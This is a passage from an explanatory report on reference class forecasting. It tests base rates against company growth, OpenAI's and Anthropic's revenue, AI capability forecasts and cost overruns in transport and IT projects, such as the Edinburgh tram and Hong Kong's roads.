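
The one-year forecasts for 3M from 2018 illustrate sharpness, which neither backtest measured. The last column is the standard deviation in percentage points, excluding the top and bottom 2.5 percent of cases.

| Peers for 3M | Chance of shrinking by 25% or more | Chance of growing by over 45% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several covariates, with PCA | 7.5% | 11.5% | 26.4 |
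| One covariate | 4.1% | 3.2% | 12.9 |
| Companies of similar size | 4.6% | 1.5% | 11.3 |
| All companies, 1950–2019 | 8.7% | 11.6% | 32.3 |

The combination with the best calibration score gave 3M a forecast twice as wide as the single covariate did, and not much narrower than the record of all American companies since 1950. 3M's sales in 2018 were $32.7 billion, so growing by 45 percent in a year would have meant adding almost $15 billion. The forecast put the chance of that at one in nine, which isn't believable. The union rule is a likely cause, because it can let in small, volatile companies that resemble 3M on only one component. If 3M's forecast is too wide, the same method's forecasts must be too narrow for some other companies, since the errors cancel out in the overall score.

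For forecasting 3M, the single covariate or even the size group looks more useful than the method that did best in the backtest. One company isn't enough to show which method is sharper in general.

### 3M, Amazon and the analysts

Theising also compared the peer groups with professional analysts' forecasts. Fifteen analysts expected 3M's sales to change by between −2.4 and +3.3 percent in 2019. These estimates fell between the 28th and 43rd percentiles of the peer group, so he saw no sign of excessive optimism, although their range was much narrower than the range of sales growth among the peers. For Amazon, 43 analysts expected growth of 14 to 23 percent, which fell between the 73rd and 80th percentiles of its peer group. Theising advised forecasters to check that there are good reasons for estimates that far above the median.

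Amazon's sales rose by 20 percent in 2019, to $280.5 billion, which put its growth at about the 79th percentile of its peer group. 3M's sales fell by about 2 percent, to $32.1 billion, at about the 29th percentile of its group. Both results were within the analysts' ranges, though 3M's was only just inside. Inflation was about 2 percent that year, so if the analysts' estimates were in inflation-adjusted dollars, like the sales in the backtest, 3M did worse than any of them expected.

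The peer groups predicted faster sales growth for 3M than for Amazon, but Amazon grew faster. The median peer grew by 6.0 percent for 3M and 2.7 percent for Amazon, and the forecast chance that sales would shrink was 34 percent for 3M and 41 percent for Amazon. Each outcome was well inside its forecast range, so neither forecast was wrong in the sense that the calibration score measures. The analysts knew things about Amazon that were not in its accounts for a single year.

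Theising's forecasts for Amazon from 1995 to 2017 support the same conclusion. Amazon grew far faster than its peer group in the first three years, with sales rising by 2,891 percent in the year after 1995 and by 823 percent in the year after that. After those three years, its growth was near the 75th percentile of its peers in most years and mostly stayed between the 50th and the 90th. Theising regards this as a sign that the method gives sensible results. It is also a sign that the covariates missed something lasting about Amazon, because otherwise its results would have been spread evenly over all percentiles. After ten such years, a forecaster could reasonably have started from the 75th percentile instead of the median.

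That kind of correction needs a track record, which a new company doesn't have. In 1995, nothing in Amazon's accounts distinguished it from thousands of other small firms, most of which never grew as Amazon did.

### Base rates for OpenAI's projections

Forecasters have made the same comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest companies that mainly develop AI models. This report is mainly about costs and schedules, but revenue helps pay for development, and it is the only quantity for which AI companies' projections, actual results and a long record of other companies are all available.

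In 2025 OpenAI reportedly expected its revenue to rise from $13 billion that year to $100 billion in 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI found seven American companies in the past fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within a decade. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*, Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten. OpenAI planned to do it in about three. Several companies that reached $10 billion quickly, including the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, had not yet passed $40 billion.

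Seven precedents are enough to show that the projection was extraordinary, but not to estimate its probability. A forecaster would also have to count the companies that reached $10 billion but didn't reach $100 billion in time.

Mauboussin, by now at Morgan Stanley, tested a longer projection. As reported in iTiger's *Oracle's Guidance Exceeds Expectations, But Historical Data Paints a Cautious Picture*, OpenAI's revenue was to rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or by 108 percent a year for five years. In Theising's records, only one company in 40 grew by more than 63 percent a year over five years, and many of the companies in those records were tiny. (Theising's figure is after inflation, but that would take only a few points off OpenAI's.)

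Morgan Stanley wrote in a note that such growth was highly improbable given history, but that past results did not make it unachievable. The rapid adoption of OpenAI's product and its high recent growth counted in its favour, as did the ability of businesses built on software and other intangible assets to expand quickly. On the other hand, there have been many disruptive technologies since 1950, and most of the fastest-growing companies grew by buying others.

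Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) recommend treating the base rate as a starting point and updating it by Bayes' theorem as results come in. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the projection will come true than if it won't. Suppose the record puts the odds at 1 to 999, and a year of results is 50 times more probable for a company that will succeed. The new odds are 50 to 999, or a chance of about 5 percent. A single good year can multiply the probability many times over and still leave the projection unlikely.

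They also suspect that some of the grand plans AI companies announced were partly meant to scare off competitors. If so, such a public projection is deliberately skewed, like a construction budget that its promoter lowers to win approval. A forecaster who corrected it as if it were an honest inside view would start from the wrong number.

By 2026 OpenAI was well ahead of the path that Mauboussin tested. Growth of 108 percent a year from $3.7 billion implies revenue of about $8 billion in 2025 and $16 billion in 2026. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025 and $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to quarterly figures in Sacra's *OpenAI*. Even if revenue in each remaining quarter of 2026 only matches the second quarter's, the year's total will be about $26 billion. OpenAI would then need to grow by 78 percent a year to reach $145 billion in 2029. In Theising's records,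 7 percent of companies grew by more than 45 percent a year over three years, and one in 40 by more than 95 percent. The growth OpenAI still needs is therefore rare for a company of any size, and rarer for a large one, but much less rare than the growth in the original projection.

### What AI companies earned in 2026

Anthropic grew even faster. Its annualised revenue, or run rate (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve or a similar calculation), was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $30 billion in early April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) found no company, in any industry or period, whose sales had grown so fast at that size without acquisitions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put the run rate at about $81 billion by the end of October.

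Most published forecasts were too low, including Anthropic's own. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's target for the end of 2026, and Muppidi reported the company's most optimistic projection for 2028 in *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow*. FutureSearch (2025) published a forecast for OpenAI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several other forecasts with what happened, including those by superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events) and those in *AI 2027* (a scenario of very rapid AI progress).

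| Forecast | Revenue expected | Run rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's target | $26 billion by the end of 2026 | $30 billion in April 2026 |
| Anthropic's optimistic projection | $70 billion in 2028 | $81 billion in October 2026 |
| FutureSearch, for OpenAI | $39 billion by mid-2027 | $40 billion in July 2026 |
| Superforecasters, for both companies | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
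| *AI 2027*, for the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

Todd's own forecast is an exception. He expected leading AI companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 and now thinks that may have been too high.

A growing company's run rate is higher than its sales over the past year. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, records third-quarter revenue equivalent to $67 billion a year, well below the $81 billion run rate that Anthropic reported a month later. Theising's records and Epoch AI's seven precedents use sales over a full year. On that basis, Anthropic has not yet earned $70 billion in a year, although it would do so within twelve months even without further growth.

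Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the whole price and OpenAI books only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). This raises Anthropic's figures relative to OpenAI's, but it can't explain an increase from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months unless the share of sales through cloud providers changed enormously.

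### Would correcting towards the base rate have helped?

For Anthropic, a correction towards the average would have made a low forecast lower. Its optimistic projection, from close to $5 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2028, required growth of 141 percent a year. The average in Theising's records over three years is 7 percent. If a forecaster had trusted Anthropic's planners as much as Kahneman and Tversky's publisher trusted himself, with a ρ of 0.6, the corrected growth rate would have been

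7 + 0.6 × (141 − 7) = 87 percent a year

and the forecast for 2028 about $33 billion. Anthropic's run rate was already higher than that by the summer of 2026.

Extending each company's recent trend worked better. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. It projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90 percent interval of February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic was ahead by the spring, within that interval. Extending OpenAI's trend seven months from $20 billion at the end of 2025 gives $41 billion, and the actual figure was just over $40 billion. Extending Anthropic's trend from $9 billion over the same period gives $34 billion, about half of the $65 billion it reached. Epoch AI had warned that growth this fast often slows, and both companies had privately told others that they expected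 less revenue than the trend implied.

Forecasts of AI capabilities were also generally too low. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasters expected less, but AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that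 what these leaders promised within six months happened within six to eighteen months.

Todd attributes his errors partly to a choice he made in early 2025. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the new pace would last or fall back to the earlier average. He often set his forecast about halfway between the two, roughly as the five-step correction would recommend with a ρ of 0.5, but the faster pace continued.

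These misses are weaker evidence against base rates than their number suggests. They all concern one technology over the same year and a half, so one surprise, that progress did not slow down, could explain nearly all of them. Forecasters who relied on the past did well on economic effects. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd finds that there has been none.

How well base rates appear to predict growth also depends on which companies are compared. OpenAI and Anthropic attract attention because they grew. In You and Bye's survey of the industry, every other company devoted to developing AI models, including Mistral and the Chinese developers, had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Someone who predicted in 2023 that a typical AI developer would not reach $10 billion would have been right about nearly all of them. Base rates failed for the two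 companies that mattered most to the size of the industry, but that failure would barely affect a score that counts every company equally.

Growth may now be slowing. According to You and Bye, the two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. They say programming agents, which took off in late 2025, may have caused a temporary burst, as ChatGPT did earlier. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then about threefold in 2024. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports that Anthropic warned in its filing for investors that growth may slow sharply. The record of very large companies also suggests a slowdown. In the top 1 percent of companies by sales, the size class to which Theising and colleagues assigned Amazon, no company grew by more than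 45 percent in a year.

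## How well does the method predict the cost and duration of engineering and software projects?

Public works projects have a budget from before construction and a final cost to compare it with, which AI projects mostly lack. Governments have used reference class forecasting for public works since 2004, usually in a simpler version than Theising's. Planners forecast the cost overrun instead of the cost itself, and they group past projects by type, such as road or rail, instead of ranking them on covariates.

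### Turning past overruns into an uplift

In the data that Flyvbjerg reports, rail projects cost an average of 45 percent more than budgeted, bridges and tunnels 34 percent more, and roads 20 percent more, all after adjusting for inflation. Budgets had not become more accurate in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argued that poor data and crude models could not be the main cause, because they would produce overestimates as well as underestimates, and the errors would shrink as methods improved. But if planners still underestimate the cost of roads by as much as they did decades ago, forecasters can put old and new roads in the same reference class.

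To find an uplift, the forecaster sorts the past overruns from lowest to highest and picks the one that matches the risk the client will accept. If F(x) is the share of past projects with an overrun of x or less, then

uplift = F⁻¹(1 − accepted risk of going over budget)

Flyvbjerg's reference class for roads had 172 projects, and 90 percent of them had overruns of 45 percent or less. A client who will accept only a one-in-ten chance of overspending on a road therefore adds 45 percent to the budget.

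| Type of project | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% risk | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20% | 15% | 32% |

A metro with an estimated cost of £300 million would need a budget of £420 million for a 50 percent chance of avoiding an overrun, and £471 million for an 80 percent chance. Flyvbjerg's paper gives the second figure as £504 million, but that is the budget for a 90 percent chance, which requires adding 68 percent to the estimate.

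Since August 2004, local authorities seeking money from Britain's Department for Transport for large projects have had to allow for such uplifts. Flyvbjerg considered the 50 percent level suitable for funders with many projects, because they can use savings on one to pay for overruns on another, but his own averages suggest that it would leave them short. A funder of ten bridges estimated at £100 million each would set aside £1.23 billion, but with an average overrun of 34 percent the bridges would cost £1.34 billion. About half would cost less than their enlarged budgets, but the worst overruns would be much bigger than the savings. A funder with a large portfolio should add the average overrun instead, as long as there is enough data to estimate it.

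### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering consultancy Arup reviewed the plans for Line 2, a tram line in Edinburgh, for the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a council-owned company called Transport Initiatives Edinburgh, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup instead applied the rail uplifts to the base cost, which gave £357 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. Arup thought these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the decision to build and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage. Edinburgh later built a line with a different scope, so there is no final cost to compare with Arup's forecast.

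For that line, from the airport to Newhaven, tie gradually abandoned the outside view. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), tie classified the tram in 2005 as "standard civil engineering", a class that contained only three projects, all roads. This lowered the starting uplift from 66 to 44 percent. The company then cut it to 24 percent, arguing that it was managing its risks well. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* records the risk manager's explanation that the allowance for a non-standard project "would just compromise the deliverability of the system".

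The final business case, in December 2007, included no uplift. Instead, tie relied on a Monte Carlo simulation, for which the project team lists everything that might go wrong and gives each item a probability and a range of costs. A computer then simulates the project thousands of times, randomly drawing which mishaps occur and how much they cost, and the spread of the totals is the forecast. In the simulation, about £49 million had a 90% chance of covering the risks. Adding this to the base cost of £449 million gave a total of £498 million, well within the £545 million available.

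Government guidance set the risk allowance at the average simulated risk plus 6 percent of the total. The company, tie, argued that its nine-in-ten allowance was larger and therefore more cautious. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked the arithmetic for the project including a planned branch line. The average simulated risk was £38.6 million and the 6 percent was £34.0 million, so the guidance required £72.6 million. The company had allowed £51.6 million, which was £21.0 million less.

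The 2004 rail uplifts would have given much higher figures than the business case. The table applies them to the 2007 base cost. The final costs are from the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations*.

| Airport to Newhaven | £ million |
|---|---|
| Base cost, 2007 | 449 |
| Business case, 2007 | 498 |
| Available funding | 545 |
| Rail uplift for a 50% risk | 629 |
| Rail uplift for a 20% risk | 705 |
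| Rail uplift for a 10% risk | 754 |
| Cost of the shortened line, opened in 2014 | 836 |
| Shortened line plus the 2019 budget for the rest | 1,043 |

The comparison is approximate because the final costs include inflation, which the uplifts leave out. Still, a forecast from the rail class would have shown councillors that the project would probably run out of money. Even a budget with a 50% chance of being enough was £84 million more than the available funding.

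The method would not have predicted how badly Edinburgh's tram project went. The council ran out of money and ended the line at York Place, in the city centre. Even this shortened line cost more than the figure that the full line should have had only a 10% chance of exceeding. That doesn't discredit the rail class, because one project in ten should exceed that figure, and people study Edinburgh's tram because it went wrong.

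The simulation was especially poor at the upper end of the cost range. In February 2008, tie allowed £28 million for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget and only £3 million more for a 90 percent chance. Among past rail projects, going from 80 to 90 percent raised the uplift from 57 to 68 percent, a difference of £49 million on tie's base cost. The team had underestimated how much individual items could cost. It allowed about £11.5 million for risk in moving underground pipes and cables, but the overrun was about £50 million.

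### The extension to Newhaven

When the council returned to the missing section, it commissioned a reference class forecast. Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project* started with 152 light rail projects from around the world. The forecasters tested whether overruns depended on a project's region, length, date or type. Only type made a statistically significant difference, with extensions having smaller overruns than new lines. The forecasters therefore kept only 89 extensions.

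This is a basic way of choosing covariates from data. A significance test shows whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain, but unlike Theising's backtest, it doesn't show whether separating them improves forecasts. With only 152 projects, it can also easily miss a real difference.

| Extensions | Average | 50% risk | 20% risk | 10% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun | 32% | 17% | 57% | 86% | 104% |
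| Schedule overrun | 25% | 3% | 35% | 65% | 82% |

The council's budget of £207.3 million included a base cost of about £164 million and a contingency of 26 percent. In the reference class, 61 percent of projects had stayed within a contingency of that size. The forecast gave a 50 percent chance of completion by 4 July 2023 and an 80 percent chance by November 2024.

City of Edinburgh Council's *Edinburgh Tram York Place to Newhaven Project Delivery* (2024) records that the extension opened in June 2023. The median forecast was therefore off by about a month after more than four years that included the pandemic. Scottish Financial Review's *Edinburgh Council settles in tram law firm case* (2026) quotes the council's leader saying the project came in on time and on budget. But in April 2024 the council had not yet settled the final account with its main contractor. The result is encouraging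 but isn't a severe test of the forecast, because an opening in 2025 would also have been within the range.

Whether the budget looked adequate depended on the choice of class. The project would cost £192 million with the median uplift of 17 percent for extensions, which is under the budget, but £230 million with the 2004 guidance's 40 percent uplift for all rail projects, which is over it. Experts disagree about how narrow the class should be. Flyvbjerg and Budzier had advised against using light rail alone, because its overruns were statistically similar to those of other rail projects and a narrower class would discard useful data. The inquiry still recommended guidance specific to light rail, according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*.

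### A test on Hong Kong's roads

*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) uses estimates and outcomes from 25 roads that each cost more than HK$100 million. The Hong Kong government estimates a road's cost and completion date at three stages, so the study could show how uplifts shrink as a design becomes more definite.

| Stage of the estimate | Cost uplift, 50% risk | Cost uplift, 20% risk | Time uplift, 50% risk | Time uplift, 20% risk |
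|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project accepted in principle | 13% | 44% | 26% | 75% |
| Resources earmarked | 7% | 34% | 22% | 53% |
| Ready for tender | −1% | 14% | 8% | 26% |

An uplift is therefore only valid for estimates from the same stage. A planner who used the first row for a road that was ready for tender would set aside about three times as much as needed to keep the risk of a cost overrun at 20 percent. The table also shows that planners underestimated time by more than cost at every stage. A typical project spent more than half its duration in design, planning and public consultation before construction began.

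Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the cost uplifts for the first stage on the 18 projects with usable data. They removed one project at a time, calculated the uplift from the rest, and checked whether it would have covered the removed project. The uplift for a 50 percent risk was enough for 9 projects, and the uplift for a 20 percent risk was enough for 14, or 78 percent. They concluded that the reference class was robust.

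But this test could hardly have failed. In any set of 18 different numbers, exactly nine are each below the median of the other 17, so the score for the 50 percent uplift will always be 9 out of 18, even if the numbers are random. The score for the 20 percent uplift will always be 13 or 14 if it is calculated the way the study's figures imply. Testing whether the class can forecast would have required using earlier roads to predict later ones, as Theising did with companies.

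Comparing Hong Kong's roads with those in other countries is more informative. For 863 roads in 34 countries, the average overrun was 20 percent for cost and 38 percent for time. The Hong Kong averages at the first stage were 11 percent for cost and 58 percent for time. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few Hong Kong roads, only a very large difference would have been.

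### Do uplifts stay accurate once planners use them?

A reference class of old projects shows how wrong budgets were before planners added uplifts to correct them. If the uplifts make planners more careful, future overruns should be smaller and the old uplifts too large. This may have happened in Britain. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote a transport official who said in 2012 that costs were under control and that the uplifts were too high compared with actual results. This is only an anecdote, and projects may be staying within budget because their budgets are generous.

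Flyvbjerg had warned that contractors might spend a reserve just because it is there. In Hong Kong, he and his co-authors suggested dividing the reserve between levels of management. The contract manager could spend the first 10 percent, the project manager could spend another 10 percent, and whoever oversees the whole portfolio would hold a further 20 percent. The reserve would then cover the project up to about the 80 percent level, but nobody working on the project could spend the full amount without asking.

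The reference classes also need updating. Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the 2004 rail data with a larger and newer set, and found smaller overruns at the 40th percentile but larger ones at the 80th. The Department for Transport has since commissioned new figures. Oxford Global Project's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* adds more projects to each class and covers estimates from earlier project stages. The United States has less experience with the method because planners there have not widely adopted it, although the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005 (Park 2021, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*).

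### Comparisons with other methods

One simulation did badly in the Edinburgh case. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management more systematically, using data from real projects. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

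Earned value management extrapolates from the work done so far. In its simplest form,

forecast cost = total budget × money spent so far ÷ budgeted cost of the work done so far

If a team with a budget of £100 million has spent £50 million on work that should have cost £40 million, the forecast final cost is £125 million. A client who is deciding whether to start a project can use a reference class but not this formula, which needs a project that is already under way.

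*Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, examines how to choose the reference class. The researchers interviewed 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy, who ranked project characteristics, such as industry or size, by how well they identify similar projects. They then tested the top six characteristics, separately and together, on 52 real projects from the same managers. The table shows how many percentage points the uplifts added to the accuracy of the original forecasts.

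| Number of characteristics | Gain for time | Gain for cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 6.89 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 3.15 |

Accuracy improved as the number of characteristics rose to five, then fell slightly with six, probably because each added characteristic makes the projects in a class more alike but leaves fewer of them. If every characteristic has three levels (low, medium and high), two characteristics divide 52 projects into 9 classes, with an average of about six projects each. Five characteristics create 243 classes, most of which must be empty.

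It is therefore surprising that five characteristics did so well, and the exact number deserves little trust. Adding the fifth improved time forecasts by more than the second, third and fourth combined, which looks more like a quirk of these 52 projects than a general rule. The gains are also modest, since even the best combination improved cost forecasts by less than 4 points.

Theising's LARD rule, which adds up rank deviations, keeps a fixed share of the candidates however many covariates it uses, so it avoids empty classes. When there are few candidates, though, the peers it keeps are not very similar to the target.

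Servranckx and colleagues also tried making the uplift larger when overruns in the class varied widely. This made the forecasts worse than using no uplift, by an average of 6.4 points for time and 4.1 for cost. They suggest the larger uplift overcorrected. A large safety margin is meant to be more than most projects need, so it will do badly in any test of how close the forecast comes to the outcome. A budget that includes one may still be right for a client who can't afford to overspend.

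### Different groupings, different uplifts

For transport, the usual reference classes are administrative categories such as light rail and metro. In May 2026, AI IQ Blog's *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* described a study of mass transit projects in the United States that replaced these categories with groups formed by a clustering algorithm. The blogger grouped the projects by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and type of rolling stock, without using costs or delays. The new groups changed both the uplifts at each level of risk and the spread of overruns within groups.

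The post gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether the changes would matter to a budget. A change in the uplift also doesn't show that the new groups are better, since any regrouping of a small dataset, even a random one, will move the percentiles. The blogger sensibly recommends that forecasters try several groupings and report how much the result depends on them, but a forecaster would still need a backtest like Theising's to choose between them.

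Some projects may have no suitable reference class. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says the method doesn't apply to nuclear power plants with radically different designs. Kahneman and Tversky, by contrast, thought percentage overruns could be compared across technologies. Their argument is plausible where overruns come mainly from optimism, which is much the same in any industry, but weaker where overruns come from technical problems that a new design creates.

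### Software estimation by analogy

Long before Theising, software engineers chose the covariates that had best predicted past projects. Martin Shepperd and Chris Schofield described their method, estimation by analogy, in 1997. It uses the work that went into similar programs to predict the total work a new program will take, rather than its overrun.

Each past project is described by features known at the start, such as the number of interfaces or the development method. The forecaster puts the numerical features on a common scale and measures the distance between the new project and each old one:

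distance = √((difference on feature 1)² + (difference on feature 2)² + …)

The forecast is the effort spent on the nearest project, or the average for the nearest few. Shepperd and Schofield's software chose which features to include by trying the possible combinations on past projects, predicting each project from the others. Unlike in Hong Kong, this leave-one-out test can distinguish good choices of features from poor ones, because the forecast depends on the project's features and a poor choice produces large errors. A computer can try all 1,023 combinations of ten features, but Theising had 27 covariates and had to take shortcuts.

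Shepperd and Schofield tested the method on nine industrial datasets covering 275 projects. It was more accurate than stepwise regression, a standard statistical method, on all nine. The datasets averaged only about 30 projects each, which is encouraging for anyone with a small candidate set. But like Theising, they chose the features that gave the most accurate forecasts and scored them on the same past cases, which makes the method look more accurate than it would be on new projects. In later comparisons by other researchers, analogy-based forecasts were more accurate on some datasets and regression on others.

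The usual measure of accuracy in these studies also has a flaw. It is the average of

relative error = |actual effort − forecast| ÷ actual effort

A forecast that is too low has an error of at most 100 percent, even if the forecast is zero, but a forecast of three times the actual figure has an error of 200 percent. Forecasting low can therefore improve a method's score, even though reference class forecasting is supposed to correct underestimates. The forecast is also a single number, so a client can't use it to work out how much to set aside for a bad outcome.

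### IT projects and the problem with averages

Bad outcomes are particularly important in software. When Flyvbjerg published his uplifts for transport, he could give only a range of 10 to 200 percent for IT, with no distribution behind it. In 2022, he and several co-authors reported that cost overruns in a sample of 5,392 IT projects follow a power law. Most projects have small overruns, but a few have enormous ones, and these are far more common than a normal distribution would predict. They proposed that this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can cause problems in many others.

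Under a power law, the chance that an overrun is greater than x, for any x above some minimum m, is proportional to

(m ÷ x)^α

where α (alpha) determines how quickly large overruns become rare. If α is 1, an overrun of 400 percent or more is half as common as one of 200 percent or more, and one of 800 percent is half as common again.

This makes the average overrun very hard to estimate. Among projects with overruns above m, the average overrun is α × m ÷ (α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The table shows how this average changes across three invented values of α, with m at 50 percent.

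| α | Median overrun above m | Average overrun above m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% | 150% |
| 1.2 | 89% | 300% |
| 1.1 | 94% | 550% |

A small change in α hardly affects the median but more than triples the average. The average of a sample therefore depends on whether it includes one of the extreme overruns. An uplift based on the average would be too high for nearly all projects and far too low for the few that go badly wrong. A funder can safely plan on the average overrun across many bridges but not across many IT projects, because one IT project might use up the whole reserve.

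Transport has a milder form of the same problem. For the tram extensions in the Newhaven forecast, the average overrun was almost twice the median. In a class of 63 light rail projects that Flyvbjerg and Budzier examined, 6 percent had overruns of at least 143 percent. A forecaster who drew 20 peers at random from projects like these would have a 29 percent chance of drawing none with an overrun that large.

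## What happens when comparable projects are few and the technology changes quickly?

Someone forecasting an AI project may struggle to find even 20 peers. Theising's method keeps a fixed share of the candidates, so at 5 percent it needs 400 candidates to produce 20 peers. From a record of 45 training runs, it would select two. To get 20 peers from that record, the forecaster would have to keep 44 percent of the runs, and many of those might not be very similar to her project.

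Long lists of projects also get shorter when a forecaster needs figures for each one. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects looked at 87 storage and research facilities for *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), which forecast the cost of Switzerland's planned repository. The consultancy had data on cost overruns for only 22 waste stores. Three of these were unfinished, so it used their latest cost estimates instead of final costs, and warned that this could make the forecast too low.

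### What a few peers can show

A small group still supports an exact statement if the peers and the new project are exchangeable. This means that, before seeing any outcomes, the forecaster has no reason to expect one project's outcome to be higher than another's, so swapping their names would change nothing. With n peers, the new project is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order from lowest to highest. It follows that

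chance of exceeding every peer = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

chance of falling between the lowest and highest peer = (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

| Peers | Chance of exceeding them all | Chance of falling within their range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% |
| 9 | 10% | 80% |
| 19 | 5% | 90% |
| 99 | 1% | 98% |

The new run would therefore have only a one in three chance of falling within the range of the two peers from the 45 training runs.

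These figures hold for any distribution, including one with a few enormous overruns, but they don't show how far above the highest peer the new outcome might be. They are also averages over many possible groups, and the peers in any one group may happen to lie close together. Even if all the projects are independent, about one in five groups of nine has a range that covers less than 70 percent of future outcomes.

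An uplift read straight from a small peer group is slightly too low. Suppose the eighth-lowest overrun among ten peers was 50 percent. The new project's overrun is equally likely to fall in any of 11 places in the ranking, and eight of those are below the eighth peer. A 50 percent uplift therefore has an 8 in 11 chance of being enough, which is 73 percent rather than 80. With the 1,074 peers that Theising found for 3M, the difference is negligible.

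Exchangeability is a strong assumption for AI projects. Suppose 20 training runs come from four companies, five from each, and a fifth company is planning its first run. If each company always overran by its own fixed percentage, the 20 runs would provide only four independent observations. The chance that the fifth company's overrun exceeds all the others would then be one in five, instead of the one in 21 it would be if all the runs were exchangeable.

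In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate how many independent projects would be as informative about the average:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of projects in each group and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If r is 0.5, the 20 runs provide about as much information as seven independent runs (20 ÷ 3). Runs that use the same generation of chips or take place in the same year are correlated further, because one chip shortage can delay them all.

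### Choosing covariates by accident

A small record also makes it hard to tell which characteristics matter. Suppose a forecaster tests 27 covariates, as many as Theising had, and none of them has anything to do with the outcome. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing a significance test at the usual level. If the covariates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁷ = 75 percent

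Theising's covariates overlapped a lot, so the figure for them would be lower. He chose them by forecast score, which carries the same risk, and chance affects the scores more when there are few cases.

Irrelevant covariates that pass the test by chance will also seem to be fairly strong predictors, because with 20 projects a covariate needs a correlation of about 0.44 with the outcome to pass. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of covariates tested. That raises the required correlation to about 0.65, which many useful covariates would fail to reach. A forecaster with 20 or 45 cases is better off choosing one or two covariates, such as project size, in advance and for reasons that don't depend on the data.

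Small samples can also hide real differences, as with Hong Kong's roads. In the Swiss study, the median overrun was 40 percent for 11 projects to store high-level nuclear waste and 73 percent for 11 projects to store less radioactive waste. According to a statistical test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. Neither group differed significantly from 194 nuclear reactors, so the researchers put all 216 projects into one class, 90 percent of them reactors.

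With groups this small, though, the test also found no significant difference between high-level waste stores and 11 of the shallower underground mines. The researchers excluded mines because they differed from the nuclear projects as a whole, which were mostly reactors.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier reasoned similarly about a Canadian hydroelectric dam in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019). The average cost overrun was 41 percent for 19 Canadian dams and 99 percent for dams elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant, so they recommended using dams from every country. This is sensible because an average of 19 such variable figures is unreliable, but Canadian dams may still be less risky.

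### Outcomes beyond the record

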